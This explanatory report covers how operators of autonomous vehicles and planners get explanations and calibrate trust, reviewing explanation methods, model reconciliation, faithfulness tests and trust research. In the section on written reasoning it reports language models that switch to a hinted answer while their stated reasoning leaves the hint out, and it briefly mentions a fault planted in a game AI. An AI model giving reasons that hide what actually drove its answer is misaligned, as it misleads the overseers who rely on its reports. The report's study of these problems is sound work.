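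Participants who saw the extra information reported more effort in both experiments. Srivastava and colleagues claim that the information also made people more confident in their own performance, whether or not the AI was reliable, but this effect was not significant in the experiment with the unreliable AI. The information also did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI's capabilities (p = 0.48), even though it changed how often they followed bad advice.

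The researchers also asked some participants to mark each chart of the proposed trajectory as good, bad or "maybe". These participants tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating, and marking the charts had no statistically significant effect on their agreement with the AI. Getting people to engage with a display is evidently not enough if it lacks the information they need.

The experiments had no time limit, which suits a vehicle that needs approval before it changes route. The operator could look at the recovery deadline and the current and form a view before seeing the proposed detour. If the vehicle has already turned, the operator mainly needs to know where it is going and whether to stop it.

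### Before, during or after the mission?

Endsley and the US Air Force have argued that machine learning makes live displays more important, because operators' training goes out of date as the system changes. Christopher Miller argued nearly the opposite in 2021. He expected people in a demanding military operation to be too busy to review what an AI is doing, so they would need the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The National Academies committee left the question open and asked for research on what information to provide at each time.

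Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, build on Miller's argument but still see a role for the live display. Their example is a US Air Force system that proposes ways to stop small hostile drones. It may act on its own authority under certain conditions, which can confuse operators who don't know those conditions. The system also gives no reason when an option is unavailable.

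Their plan is to give operators the information in stages. Training would cover the system's purpose and design, and a briefing before each mission would explain how it approaches the task in the expected environment. During the mission, the screen could list each drone's permitted actions, the rule of engagement behind each permission, and the permissions likely to apply as the drone moves. An after-action review would then correct any misunderstandings. As operators gained experience, the screen could show less during missions.

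Barber and colleagues would also let operators turn the amount of information up or down, including by spoken request. They acknowledge that this control could worsen misplaced trust. An operator who already trusts the system too much has little reason to ask for more detail. The paper describes a design and a planned experiment, so it does not yet show that spreading information across a mission works better.

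*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* reports a trial relevant to Miller's claim about busy operators. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about uncrewed vehicles. A fuller live display improved their accuracy, but did not make up for the accuracy they lost under greater time pressure. Even 12 seconds is long compared with Tempe, where the software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

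The experiments above varied what was on the screen, so they don't settle the dispute. To settle it, researchers would have to give the same information to one group in a briefing and to another on a live screen, then compare the groups under a heavy workload.

In the meantime, designers can reasonably decide what to show on the screen by how quickly the information changes. The underwater vehicle's position and current plan change by the minute, so they belong on the screen. The rule that makes it surface at 20 metres of position error and the detector's weakness in murky water can go in the briefing, with a short reminder on the screen when they apply. This arrangement still works when the software is updated if engineers test each version and tell operators what has changed before the next launch.

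If a vehicle changed its own rules during a mission, no briefing could cover the new rules, and the operator would have to learn them from the screen while supervising two other vehicles. For safety-critical work, that is a good reason to keep the rules fixed during each mission, at least those that determine when the vehicle acts without the operator's approval.

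## How can an operator find out why a system chose one course of action?

Suppose the underwater vehicle has finished a survey and can take either of two routes to its recovery point. The operator expects the short route to take 40 minutes and the long one 55, but the vehicle takes the long one. The live display shows where it is going and may have room for a phrase about why, but the operator needs more than that to judge whether the choice was sensible.

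A route is harder to explain than a single judgement, such as whether an image shows a crack. It consists of many actions, and a turn that looks pointless now may prove useful half an hour later. The explanation therefore has to cover what the system expected to happen and what else it could have done. The table lists several methods for doing this. The last two apply to a learned policy, which is a rule the system has acquired by trial and error for choosing an action in each situation.

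| Method | Input | Procedure | Output for the route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan trace | The plan and the log | Link each action to the later action or goal it makes possible | "Turned east to join the long route" | Ignores the alternatives |
| Contrastive question | The plan, the planning software and the operator's alternative | Force the alternative into the plan and plan again | "The short route would take 70 minutes" | The software may find no answer in time |
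| Counterfactual | The decision and a means of rerunning it | Change the situation until the choice changes | "Short route if the current cost under 15 minutes" | Many changes could flip the choice, some of them unrealistic |
| Reward decomposition | A policy that scores each aim separately | Compare two actions, aim by aim | "Long route: better on energy, worse on distance" | Shows what the policy expects, but not why |
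| Policy summary | Many decisions by the policy | Pick out revealing situations, or fit simple rules | "Usually avoids strong currents" | Can miss rare behaviour |

### Asking about a plan

A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, using a model of what each action requires, what it changes and what resources it uses. A plan trace explains an action by showing how its effects meet the requirements of later actions or the goal. For example, the vehicle surfaces to get a position fix, which it needs to find the joint it has to photograph. But a trace can't explain the choice between the short route and the long one, since both end at the recovery point.

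People who question a plan usually want to know why it does one thing and not another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90 percent were contrastive questions of this kind about a particular decision. The most common type, with 75 instances, asked why an action was in the plan at all.

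Their system turns such a question into a constraint. For example, "Why not the short route?" becomes "the plan must use the short route". The planner solves the problem again under that constraint, and a separate program checks the result against the original model. The operator sees the two plans side by side with their costs, and can add another constraint and repeat the process.

This approach has the advantage of using the planner that the operator already relies on, but it can fail to produce an answer. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems by computer, and the planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. The failure rate was highest for the question that people asked most, which was why an action is in the plan. To answer it, the planner has to find a plan without that action, and it failed in 30 of 120 attempts.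 Some of those actions may have been essential, which would have been an excellent explanation, but the planner could not prove it. An operator who gets no answer cannot tell whether the alternative is impossible or the software ran out of time.

The planner can also satisfy the wording of a question without answering it. If an operator asks why the vehicle did not surface, the new plan might have the vehicle surface for no purpose, making the operator's suggestion look worse than it is.

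Sometimes the operator's alternative is better than the planner's choice. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing a single action shortened the best plan found from about 256 units of time to about 171. The planner had missed the better plan because it had not searched every possibility. A planner with a correct model can still choose badly, so operators should be free to ask "why not?" even when they trust the model.

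Sometimes no plan can achieve everything the operator wants. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) explains such cases with two kinds of set. A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that cannot all be met together, but dropping any one makes the others achievable. A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. Suppose the vehicle can achieve any two of these goals, but not all three: finish the northern survey, inspect the southern joint, and reach the recovery point by 16:00. The three goals form one unsolvable subset, and each goal by itself is a correction set. The operator learns that one goal must be dropped and can decide which. With more goals, the sets can become too numerous to show in full. A task with 19 goals in the study had 224 unsolvable subsets and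 313 correction sets, so there must be a way to select among them.

A contrastive question is about a different plan under the same conditions, whereas a counterfactual describes what the system would have chosen under different conditions. Suppose a vehicle takes the long route because a current adds 30 minutes to the short one. It would have taken the short route if the current had added less than 15 minutes. This tells the operator how close the decision was, which is useful if the current is easing. The vehicle would also have taken the short route if the long one were 20 miles longer, but knowing that is useless to the operator.

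Counterfactuals also require a model of what else would change. For instance, a weaker current would drain less battery, which might also affect the choice. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) describes earlier work in which researchers handcrafted a causal model of an AI that plays StarCraft II to explain why it did or did not take an action. Any mistake in such a model carries over into the explanation.

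### Asking about a learned policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no plan that an operator can read. In many such systems, a neural network estimates a Q-value for each available action, which is the total expected reward from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The system picks the action with the highest value. As *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) points out, these values show a person how much higher one action scores than another, but not what the system gains or gives up by choosing it.

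Reward decomposition splits the number into parts. The designer divides the reward into meaningful types, and the network learns a separate value for each, so that the total is

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

where *s* is the situation and *a* the action. Here are some invented values for a vehicle that has to choose between pushing through a current and going around it:

| | Speed | Energy | Position accuracy | Total |
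|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Push through | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Difference | −3 | +4 | +1 | +2 |

The bottom row is a reward difference explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) also describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only enough of the advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the energy saving of 4 already outweighs the loss of 3 in speed, so "going around saves energy" is enough.

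In an example from *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent playing the video game Gopher compared moving left with moving left while firing. Moving left without firing scored 0.396 higher on one type of reward and 0.047 lower on the other, so the agent preferred it entirely because of the first type. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) used the same arithmetic to let a robot explain why it picked an object and why it picked that object over a specific alternative.

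This method normally requires designers to choose the reward types before training, and splitting the reward could affect how well the system learns. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found comparable learning with and without the split in a simulated highway environment. *TalkToAgent* (2025) offers a way to split the reward after training, by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return each part separately. Engineers would at least need to check that the parts still add up to the original reward.

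Even a correct decomposition may leave out information an operator needs. It can show that the vehicle predicts it will save energy by going around, but not which sensor reading led to that prediction or whether the prediction is right. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward-based explanations may help laypeople understand a policy's objectives but need further steps before anyone can act on them.

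A policy summary describes how the system behaves in general. One common approach is to run the policy many times, find the situations where the gap between its best and worst action is largest, and show people clips of what it does there. Another is to fit a small decision tree that imitates the policy. Both are useful in a pre-launch briefing because they help an operator predict what the vehicle will do. They are much less reliable for answering "why did it do that?" If a tree matches the policy in 95 percent of situations, the operator's question may well concern one of the other 5 percent, since those are the surprising ones. A summary would also probably miss a fault that appears only in an unusual combination of circumstances, like the one planted in the combat-game AI.

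### Model reconciliation

All of these methods can tell operators things they already know. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the differences between the operator's model and the vehicle's. If the operator had the same model as the vehicle and could plan equally well, the vehicle's best plan would need no explanation. The vehicle should therefore find the differences that make its plan seem wrong to the operator and correct only those.

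Let *R* be the machine's model and *H* the human's model, as the machine represents it. Each contains the starting situation, the goals, and the requirements, effects and costs of every action. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π under model *M*, which is infinite if the plan would fail, and let *C*\*(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan under that model. The machine has chosen a plan that is optimal in its own model:

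*C*(π, *R*) = *C*\*(*R*)

An explanation *E* is a set of changes to *H*, each of which brings it closer to *R*. The explanation is complete if the plan is also optimal in the changed model:

*C*(π, *H* + *E*) = *C*\*(*H* + *E*)

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest *E* that satisfies this condition.

In the route example, the two models might look like this:

| | Operator's model | Vehicle's model |
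|---|---|---|
| Short route without a current | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Delay from the current on the short route | None | 30 minutes |
| Long route | 55 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Battery | 80 percent | 70 percent, enough for either route |
| Water at the recovery point | Clear | Murky |

In the operator's model, the long route takes 55 minutes and the short route, which is the best plan, takes 40, so the vehicle seems to have wasted 15 minutes. The software tries each correction to the model separately. Correcting the battery level or the water leaves the short route at 40 minutes, so neither correction explains the vehicle's choice. Correcting the current raises the short route to 70 minutes, which makes the long route the best plan. The vehicle can report "a current makes the short route 70 minutes" and leave out the other corrections.

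This sends very little data over a slow link, and it gives the operator one claim to check, perhaps against a tide table. But the explanation is designed to justify one choice, and it can leave the operator's other errors uncorrected. Suppose the vehicle's plan also accounts for a speed restriction that adds 20 minutes to the long route and a following current that saves 10, and the operator is unaware of both. The long route then takes 65 minutes. That is still less than the short route's 70, so the fact about the short route is still enough to justify the choice, but the operator expects the vehicle 10 minutes too early.

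Worse, the operator may later find the speed restriction on a chart. The long route would then seem to take 75 minutes and the short one 70, so the vehicle's choice would look wrong again. To prevent this, the vehicle can give a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that will remain valid whatever the operator later learns about the remaining differences. Here it consists of the current on the short route and the following current on the long one. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps both definitions. For an operator who will work with the vehicle for months, the longer explanation seems worth the extra length.

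Finding the smallest explanation takes longer as the models diverge. In a standard block-stacking planning problem, Chakraborti and colleagues needed between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. An approximate search helped in some cases but did not guarantee completeness.

### What reconciliation takes for granted

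The machine needs a model of what the operator believes, and the 2017 paper assumes it has one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people, because nobody wants to describe everything they know to a machine. It instead uses a language model to predict how the person's beliefs differ from the robot's model, based on the person's question and the robot's records. If the prediction is wrong, the robot will correct a belief the person never held and leave the real misunderstanding in place.

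The method also assumes that the operator can work out the best plan once the facts are right. That is easy with two routes, but not with 20 waypoints and a battery limit. The machine may not be able to do it either. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete choices with continuous change, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans. An underwater vehicle with a draining battery is such a system. Its explanation might have to be limited to showing that its route is better than the one the operator had in mind, which is usually what the operator asked about.

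A more serious safety problem is that the explanation moves the operator towards the machine's model, whether or not that model is right. If the vehicle's current sensor is faulty, a well-chosen explanation will convince the operator of something false. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to argue back and correct the machine's model, but their algorithms change only the human's. They also point out that a planner that does not have to stay consistent with its own model could generate explanations that are false according to that model.

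Some evidence suggests that people find these explanations natural. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) gave 22 participants a robot's route through a damaged building and asked them to justify it by annotating a teammate's out-of-date map. Most of those given no other instructions marked all the differences. Those asked to give as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can keep explanations brief, but they don't seem to do so by default, at least when the full list of differences is short.

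Another 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. Most who asked for an explanation judged correctly. However, the researchers had drawn both maps, so the robot knew exactly what each participant believed. Participants were also warned that some plans might not work, but the study included no such plans. It therefore shows that people can understand a reconciling explanation of a workable plan, but it did not test whether they would recognize an unworkable one.

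The robot could also avoid explaining by doing what the supervisor expects. In the same study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts. Plans that matched the supervisor's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. Because of this tradeoff, *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) proposes choosing the plan and the explanation together. Saving one line of text would not justify losing 15 minutes to a current, but if the routes differed by only a minute, taking the expected one would make sense. Even then the operator might ask for an explanation, as participants did for about a third of the plans that were already optimal on their own maps.

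### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

A faithful explanation reports what produced the decision. An operator can't judge this by how plausible the explanation sounds. An operator who is told that a current would have slowed the vehicle on the shorter route will probably believe it, whether or not the vehicle took the current into account.

The basic test of an explanation is to change the claimed cause and rerun the decision. Engineers take the logged situation, set the current to zero, keep everything else the same, and let the same software choose again. If it now takes the short route, the current mattered, but if it still takes the long one, the explanation is doubtful. They should also change factors that the explanation left out. If the software chooses differently when the water is clear instead of murky, the explanation omitted a cause.

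A learned policy may behave differently from one run to the next, so a single rerun isn't enough to show why it chose a route. If the policy takes the long route in 94 of 100 runs with the current and in 12 of 100 without it, the current is clearly a major cause. If it still took the long route in 91 of 100 runs without the current, the results would not support "because of the current" as an explanation.

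The test can mislead when a decision has two sufficient causes. For example, the short route might also cross an area that the vehicle's rules forbid. Removing only the current or only the rule would not change the decision, because the other would still rule out the short route. Engineers have to remove both to see their effect. An operator who doesn't know about the rule might wait for the current to ease, order the short route, and find that the vehicle still won't take it. Reruns can also put a learned policy in a situation it never encountered in training, such as a strong drift with a current reading of zero, and its response may reveal little about its original choice.

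Planners do well on this test because the reasons for a choice are part of the mechanism that makes it. The 30-minute delay is an entry in the model, and the search uses that entry to compare routes. An explanation taken directly from the model is faithful to the planner's assumptions, but it may still be unfaithful about the search. For example, "the long route was the fastest" is false if the planner stopped searching too soon, as it did with the crates. "The fastest found in three minutes" would be more careful wording.

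A neural policy contains no entry that an operator can read to find the reason for a choice. If the system actually chooses by adding up reward values, those values are part of the mechanism, but how it derives them from sensor readings remains hidden. A decision tree fitted to the policy afterwards plays no part in the choice, so each reason taken from the tree needs testing.

### Written reasoning by language models

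The problem is most acute with language models, which write fluent reasons for their decisions, often before giving an answer. These reasons resemble a plan trace, but the network generates them as output, and factors missing from the text can influence the network.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a version of the rerun test. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. In most of these cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint that had changed it.

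Both models are now well behind the most capable ones, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. A model can also easily answer a multiple-choice question with a hint without writing down the real cause of its answer. When a model has to work through a long calculation in writing, its answer is more likely to depend partly on the text, but an operator cannot tell from the text alone whether it does. For a vehicle whose decisions come from a language model, it is sensible to treat the written reasons as a claim, and to rerun the decision with the claimed cause changed before relying on them.

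It is safer to let a planner make the decision and use the language model only to communicate with the operator about it. In a system built by Fouilhé and colleagues, language models translate the operator's question into a formal query, dedicated software computes the goal conflicts, and another language model puts the result into ordinary English. The facts in the explanation should then come from the planner's own model, but either translation can still introduce errors.

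The study compared a conversational language model with a menu of fixed questions and template answers. Its 131 participants planned a family's afternoon and could score up to 27 points. The 66 who could converse with the system averaged 20.8 points, and the 65 who used the menu averaged 20.5. The difference was not significant, but participants rated the conversational version significantly more helpful. The paper refers to "better performance" from the language model, but the scores don't support that.

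The more relevant result for faithfulness is that the system correctly interpreted 91 of the 100 questions checked. In most of the failures, it asked for needless clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up, so the language model answered without using the software that computes the conflicts. The researchers left the accuracy of the final English summaries outside the paper's scope, so the steps before the explanation are the best documented. The system ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model even in 2025. A newer model would probably do better, but that would need to be tested.

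*Mind the Prompt* (2026) adapts the wording of a planner's explanations to the user's feedback and estimated state of mind. This could help a tired operator, but the system could also learn to omit qualifications that users dislike but need. Its designers should therefore test what information the reworded explanations keep, as well as whether users like them.

Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton (2024), in *Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose a separate AI to gather explanations from many autonomous systems and tailor them to commanders, crews and auditors, possibly in undersea mine clearance. The idea is untested, and they acknowledge that it raises the new question of whether to trust the intermediary. A simple precaution for any of these designs is to show the planner's own output next to the written explanation, so that an operator who reads "a current makes the short route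 slower" can also see the planner's figures of 70 and 55.

### Explaining after the mission

Most of these checks take longer than an operator has during a mission, but a team can do them in an after-action review, where it discusses what happened, why, and what to change. Military teams replay recordings and sort each error by whether it came from perception, decision-making or execution. Sorting errors this way also works well for machines, because a vehicle that takes the wrong route due to a faulty current sensor needs a different repair from one that measured the current correctly but chose badly.

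Gu, Siu and colleagues built a tool for this at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, described in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2024). A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in the video game Minecraft. One of the two available agents follows a decision tree. It gathers materials and adapts to what the person is doing, but it cannot place blocks, so the person has to cooperate with it.

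Afterwards, the person sees synchronised videos from both points of view on a timeline that marks the agent's decisions. A chat window beside the videos is connected to GPT-4. With each question, GPT-4 receives a description of the mission and the agents, a log of events, and the time at which the person paused the video, but not the video itself. In the paper's example, the agent keeps chopping wood when the person already has enough. The person asks which phase of its decision tree the agent was in, and learns how to work with it in the next round.

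The paper doesn't report any tests of the tool on people. It describes a future study in which participants would play three rounds, with or without using the tool between rounds. The researchers might also add random faults to the agent's perception, decisions or actions to see whether participants can work out what went wrong. That would be a good test of understanding, but there is no evidence yet that the tool aligns anyone's mental model with the agent's.

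The chat window may give inaccurate explanations. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sobrín-Hidalgo and others in which a language model explained a robot's log files. People found the explanations clear, but the explanations were not consistently accurate. An earlier attempt by some of the same researchers also had significant accuracy problems. A clear but wrong answer would be particularly harmful in an after-action review, because the operator would rely on it in the next mission.

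How well a person can check GPT-4's answers depends on the agent. The decision-tree agent's log records the phase, the active branches and the decision selected at each event, so a person can compare GPT-4's answer with the rule the agent followed. The other agent uses a language model to turn instructions into actions. Its log contains the conversation and the commands, which show what the agent wrote and did but may not show why.

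A review can be shorter than an explanation given in advance. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that a person who has watched a robot drive down a corridor doesn't need to be told that the corridor was clear. Similarly, the operator who has seen the underwater vehicle arrive knows that the long route was passable and how long it took. The operator still doesn't know how long the short route would have taken, since no vehicle went that way.

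An operator can find out why a vehicle chose its route only if the log holds enough for engineers to rerun the decision. They need the sensor readings the vehicle had at the time, the routes it considered and its estimate for each, the operator's orders then in force, and the exact software version. If the log records only "took long route, strong current", engineers have an explanation but can't test it.

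## When is an operator's trust in the system well calibrated?

An operator may have only minutes to accept or overrule a vehicle's choice of route, though engineers can later spend days on a log to find out why the vehicle chose it. Nobody can check everything in minutes, so the operator's decision depends partly on trust. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, on which much later research builds, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

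Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. An operator may trust the crack detector but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they have three vehicles to watch. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if time and workload allow. Trustworthiness is what the system can do in given conditions, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

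Trust can be too high or too low. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust can lead to disuse.

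Well-calibrated trust matches a system's capabilities in each condition, not only on average. The old crack detector in the earlier example classified 80 of 100 images correctly, but it was right 98 percent of the time in clear water and 62 percent in murky water. An operator who expects it to be right 80 percent of the time therefore trusts it too little in clear water and too much in murky water.

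Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with the system's capability. If the operator expects 82 percent in clear water and 78 percent in murky water, a 36-point difference in capability produces only a 4-point difference in trust, so resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity can trust the vehicle's navigation while doubting its crack detector. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust in the detector falls when the vehicle stirs up silt and recovers when the water clears.

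Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. The graph is useful, but trust has no natural unit, so a questionnaire score of 5 out of 7 can't be directly compared with 80 percent accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at behaviour instead. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a condition reflected in the absence of both misuse and disuse. But someone who accepts a wrong answer because there was no time to check it may not have trusted the system.

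### When more trust makes the team worse

Suppose the detector classifies 100 images as "crack" or "no crack" and gets 80 right. The operator accepts or rejects each answer. Since there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one. At first the operator accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Then the manufacturer improves the look of the screen, and the operator comes to trust the detector more. The operator now accepts 79 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones.

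| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Over-reliance | 14/20 = 70% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 1/80 = about 1% |
| Correct team decisions, of 100 | 76 + 6 = 82 | 79 + 2 = 81 |

The operator now accepts seven more answers, three right and four wrong, so the team's accuracy falls by a point. A survey would record higher trust and a log would show acceptance rising from 90 to 97 percent, but neither would show the drop in accuracy.

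An operator who accepts 80 percent of the answers at random, to match the detector's accuracy, does worse than one who accepts them all. The operator would accept about 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, and reject the other 4 wrong ones. The team would then score 64 + 4 = 68, compared with 80 for accepting everything. To beat the detector, the operator has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is why resolution and specificity matter. In the earlier example, the operator who accepted the clear images and checked the murky ones scored 94 with a detector of the same overall accuracy.

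The right amount of reliance also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the weighted error total in the table rises from 144 to 181. But if rejecting a right answer is twice as bad as accepting a wrong one, perhaps because each rejection means another dive, the total falls from 22 to 20, and the increase in trust was an improvement. An operator can't tell which of these situations applies from a study that reports only one combined score.

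### How people come to trust a machine

Lee and See sort the information that people base their trust on into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People take in this information in three ways.

The analytic route is deliberate reasoning from evidence, such as comparing the detector's results in clear and murky water. It takes effort, and experts seldom make such calculations at work. The analogical route relies on categories, rules and reputation. People trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated, and an operator may trust a new vehicle because the last one from the same manufacturer was good.

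A system's reputation can mislead its operators. In an experiment described by Lee and See, people tended to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

Lee and See consider the affective, or emotional, route to trust the most powerful. People feel uneasy when a system violates their expectations, sometimes before they can say what is wrong, and this feeling influences their reasoning more than the reverse. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computers took away those cues, which the operator of an underwater vehicle never had.

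An accurate reliability figure affects trust mainly through the analytic route, while a pleasant voice or a famous brand can raise trust through the other two without making the system better. But much of the evidence for this account comes from research on trust between people. Lee and See caution that a machine has no intentions and doesn't respond to being trusted the way a colleague does.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiology

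Questionnaires are inexpensive and measure the attitude itself, but the results depend heavily on the questions. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States, but also a study of negative attitudes towards robots in which US participants had the most positive views.

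Questionnaire answers may also fail to predict what operators do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In a simulation, the aviators did several tasks at once and could hand any of four of them to automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. One questionnaire measured their general tendency to trust technology, and another, given after each trial, measured their trust in this automation. Scores on the first predicted scores on the second, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation.

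The situation mattered more than the aviators' trust in the automation. They were more likely to hand over tasks that changed constantly, such as tracking, and they followed more of the automation's prompts when their workload was higher. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Its result is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, but weak evidence that attitudes don't matter.

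Behavioural measures record whether operators delegate a task, follow a recommendation or take back control. In an earlier review, Ranes and others judged these the best measures for military aviation. But behaviour can change for reasons other than trust. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes an experiment in which software proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see the reasons for a proposal, they complied twice as often, and their compliance no longer correlated with their trust. They seem to have needed trust less once they could judge the reasons themselves. Researchers also need to score each decision against the correct answer, as in the table.

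Physiological measures such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator. Ranes and colleagues left them out because the measures they considered suitable for aviation all track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. An operator's heart rate may rise because they doubt the vehicle or because a storm is approaching the recovery ship.

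*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes using such signals to estimate trust and adjust a system's explanations in real time. The framework is conceptual and presents no new data. One of its rules is that when the AI performs badly, the system should offer "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust". This rule would be dangerous if designers followed it literally. A correction or a fallback could help, but reassurance would encourage operators to trust the system when they ought to trust it less.

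### Calibrating trust without explanations

The simplest way to calibrate operators' trust is to tell them how often the system has been right. In a trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, this feedback corrected much of people's overtrust in an AI within a few rounds. Separate accuracy figures for each set of conditions are better than one overall figure, because they help operators adjust their trust as conditions change, as well as get its average level right.

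Feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory. If the detector misses a crack, the error may go unnoticed for years. A short record is also weak evidence about rare failures. A vehicle that fails in one mission out of ten has about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 missions without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 missions without a failure, under conditions like those of the next mission.

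A confidence score can help an operator decide which of a system's answers to accept. Suppose a detector marks 50 images "90 percent" and gets 45 right, and marks another 50 "70 percent" and gets 35 right. If the operator would get 40 of the second group right alone, the operator can reach 85 correct answers by accepting the detector's answers for the first group and judging the second group without it, compared with 80 for the detector alone. If the detector marked every image "80 percent", its scores would match its accuracy just as well, but they would not help the operator choose which images to check. Scores also become unreliable in conditions missing from the data engineers used to set them, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

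Training can provide both experience and facts, but experience may only raise trust. Lee and See report that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. A description can also raise trust. In another study, operators who read what an automated system was for started with high trust in its purpose. A briefing should therefore include examples of the system failing, and guidance on when to use it, as Lange and colleagues gave their players.

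Choosing naturally suspicious operators is not a safe substitute for training. In one experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust.

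With graded exposure, operators first use the system where mistakes do little harm, and it receives more authority only after it has performed well. This lets operators see the system fail before a failure could hurt anyone. However, each stage adds new conditions, so a good record in calm, clear water is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a strong current at night.

### Pilots and AI dogfights

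Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), used graded exposure in air combat. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme's web page, the pilot would choose the strategy, targets and weapons, while software handled the details of manoeuvring and engagement. Pilots would have to trust the software in close-range dogfights before moving on to fights beyond visual range.

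The programme aimed to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust. Increasing trust calibrates it only if pilots initially trust the software less than it deserves. This assumption is plausible. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* observes that a pilot may use an autopilot much like the buttons in a lift, yet would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. However, the assumption could become false as the software gains a reputation for winning.

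In the first phase, researchers simulated dogfights involving several aircraft and measured pilots' physiology and trust in AI during flights, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the company SoarTech developed a method for modelling and measuring pilots' trust, and tested a display that told them how trustworthy the AI was. Such a display could improve the calibration of pilots' trust without explaining the AI's manoeuvres, provided its estimate is accurate.

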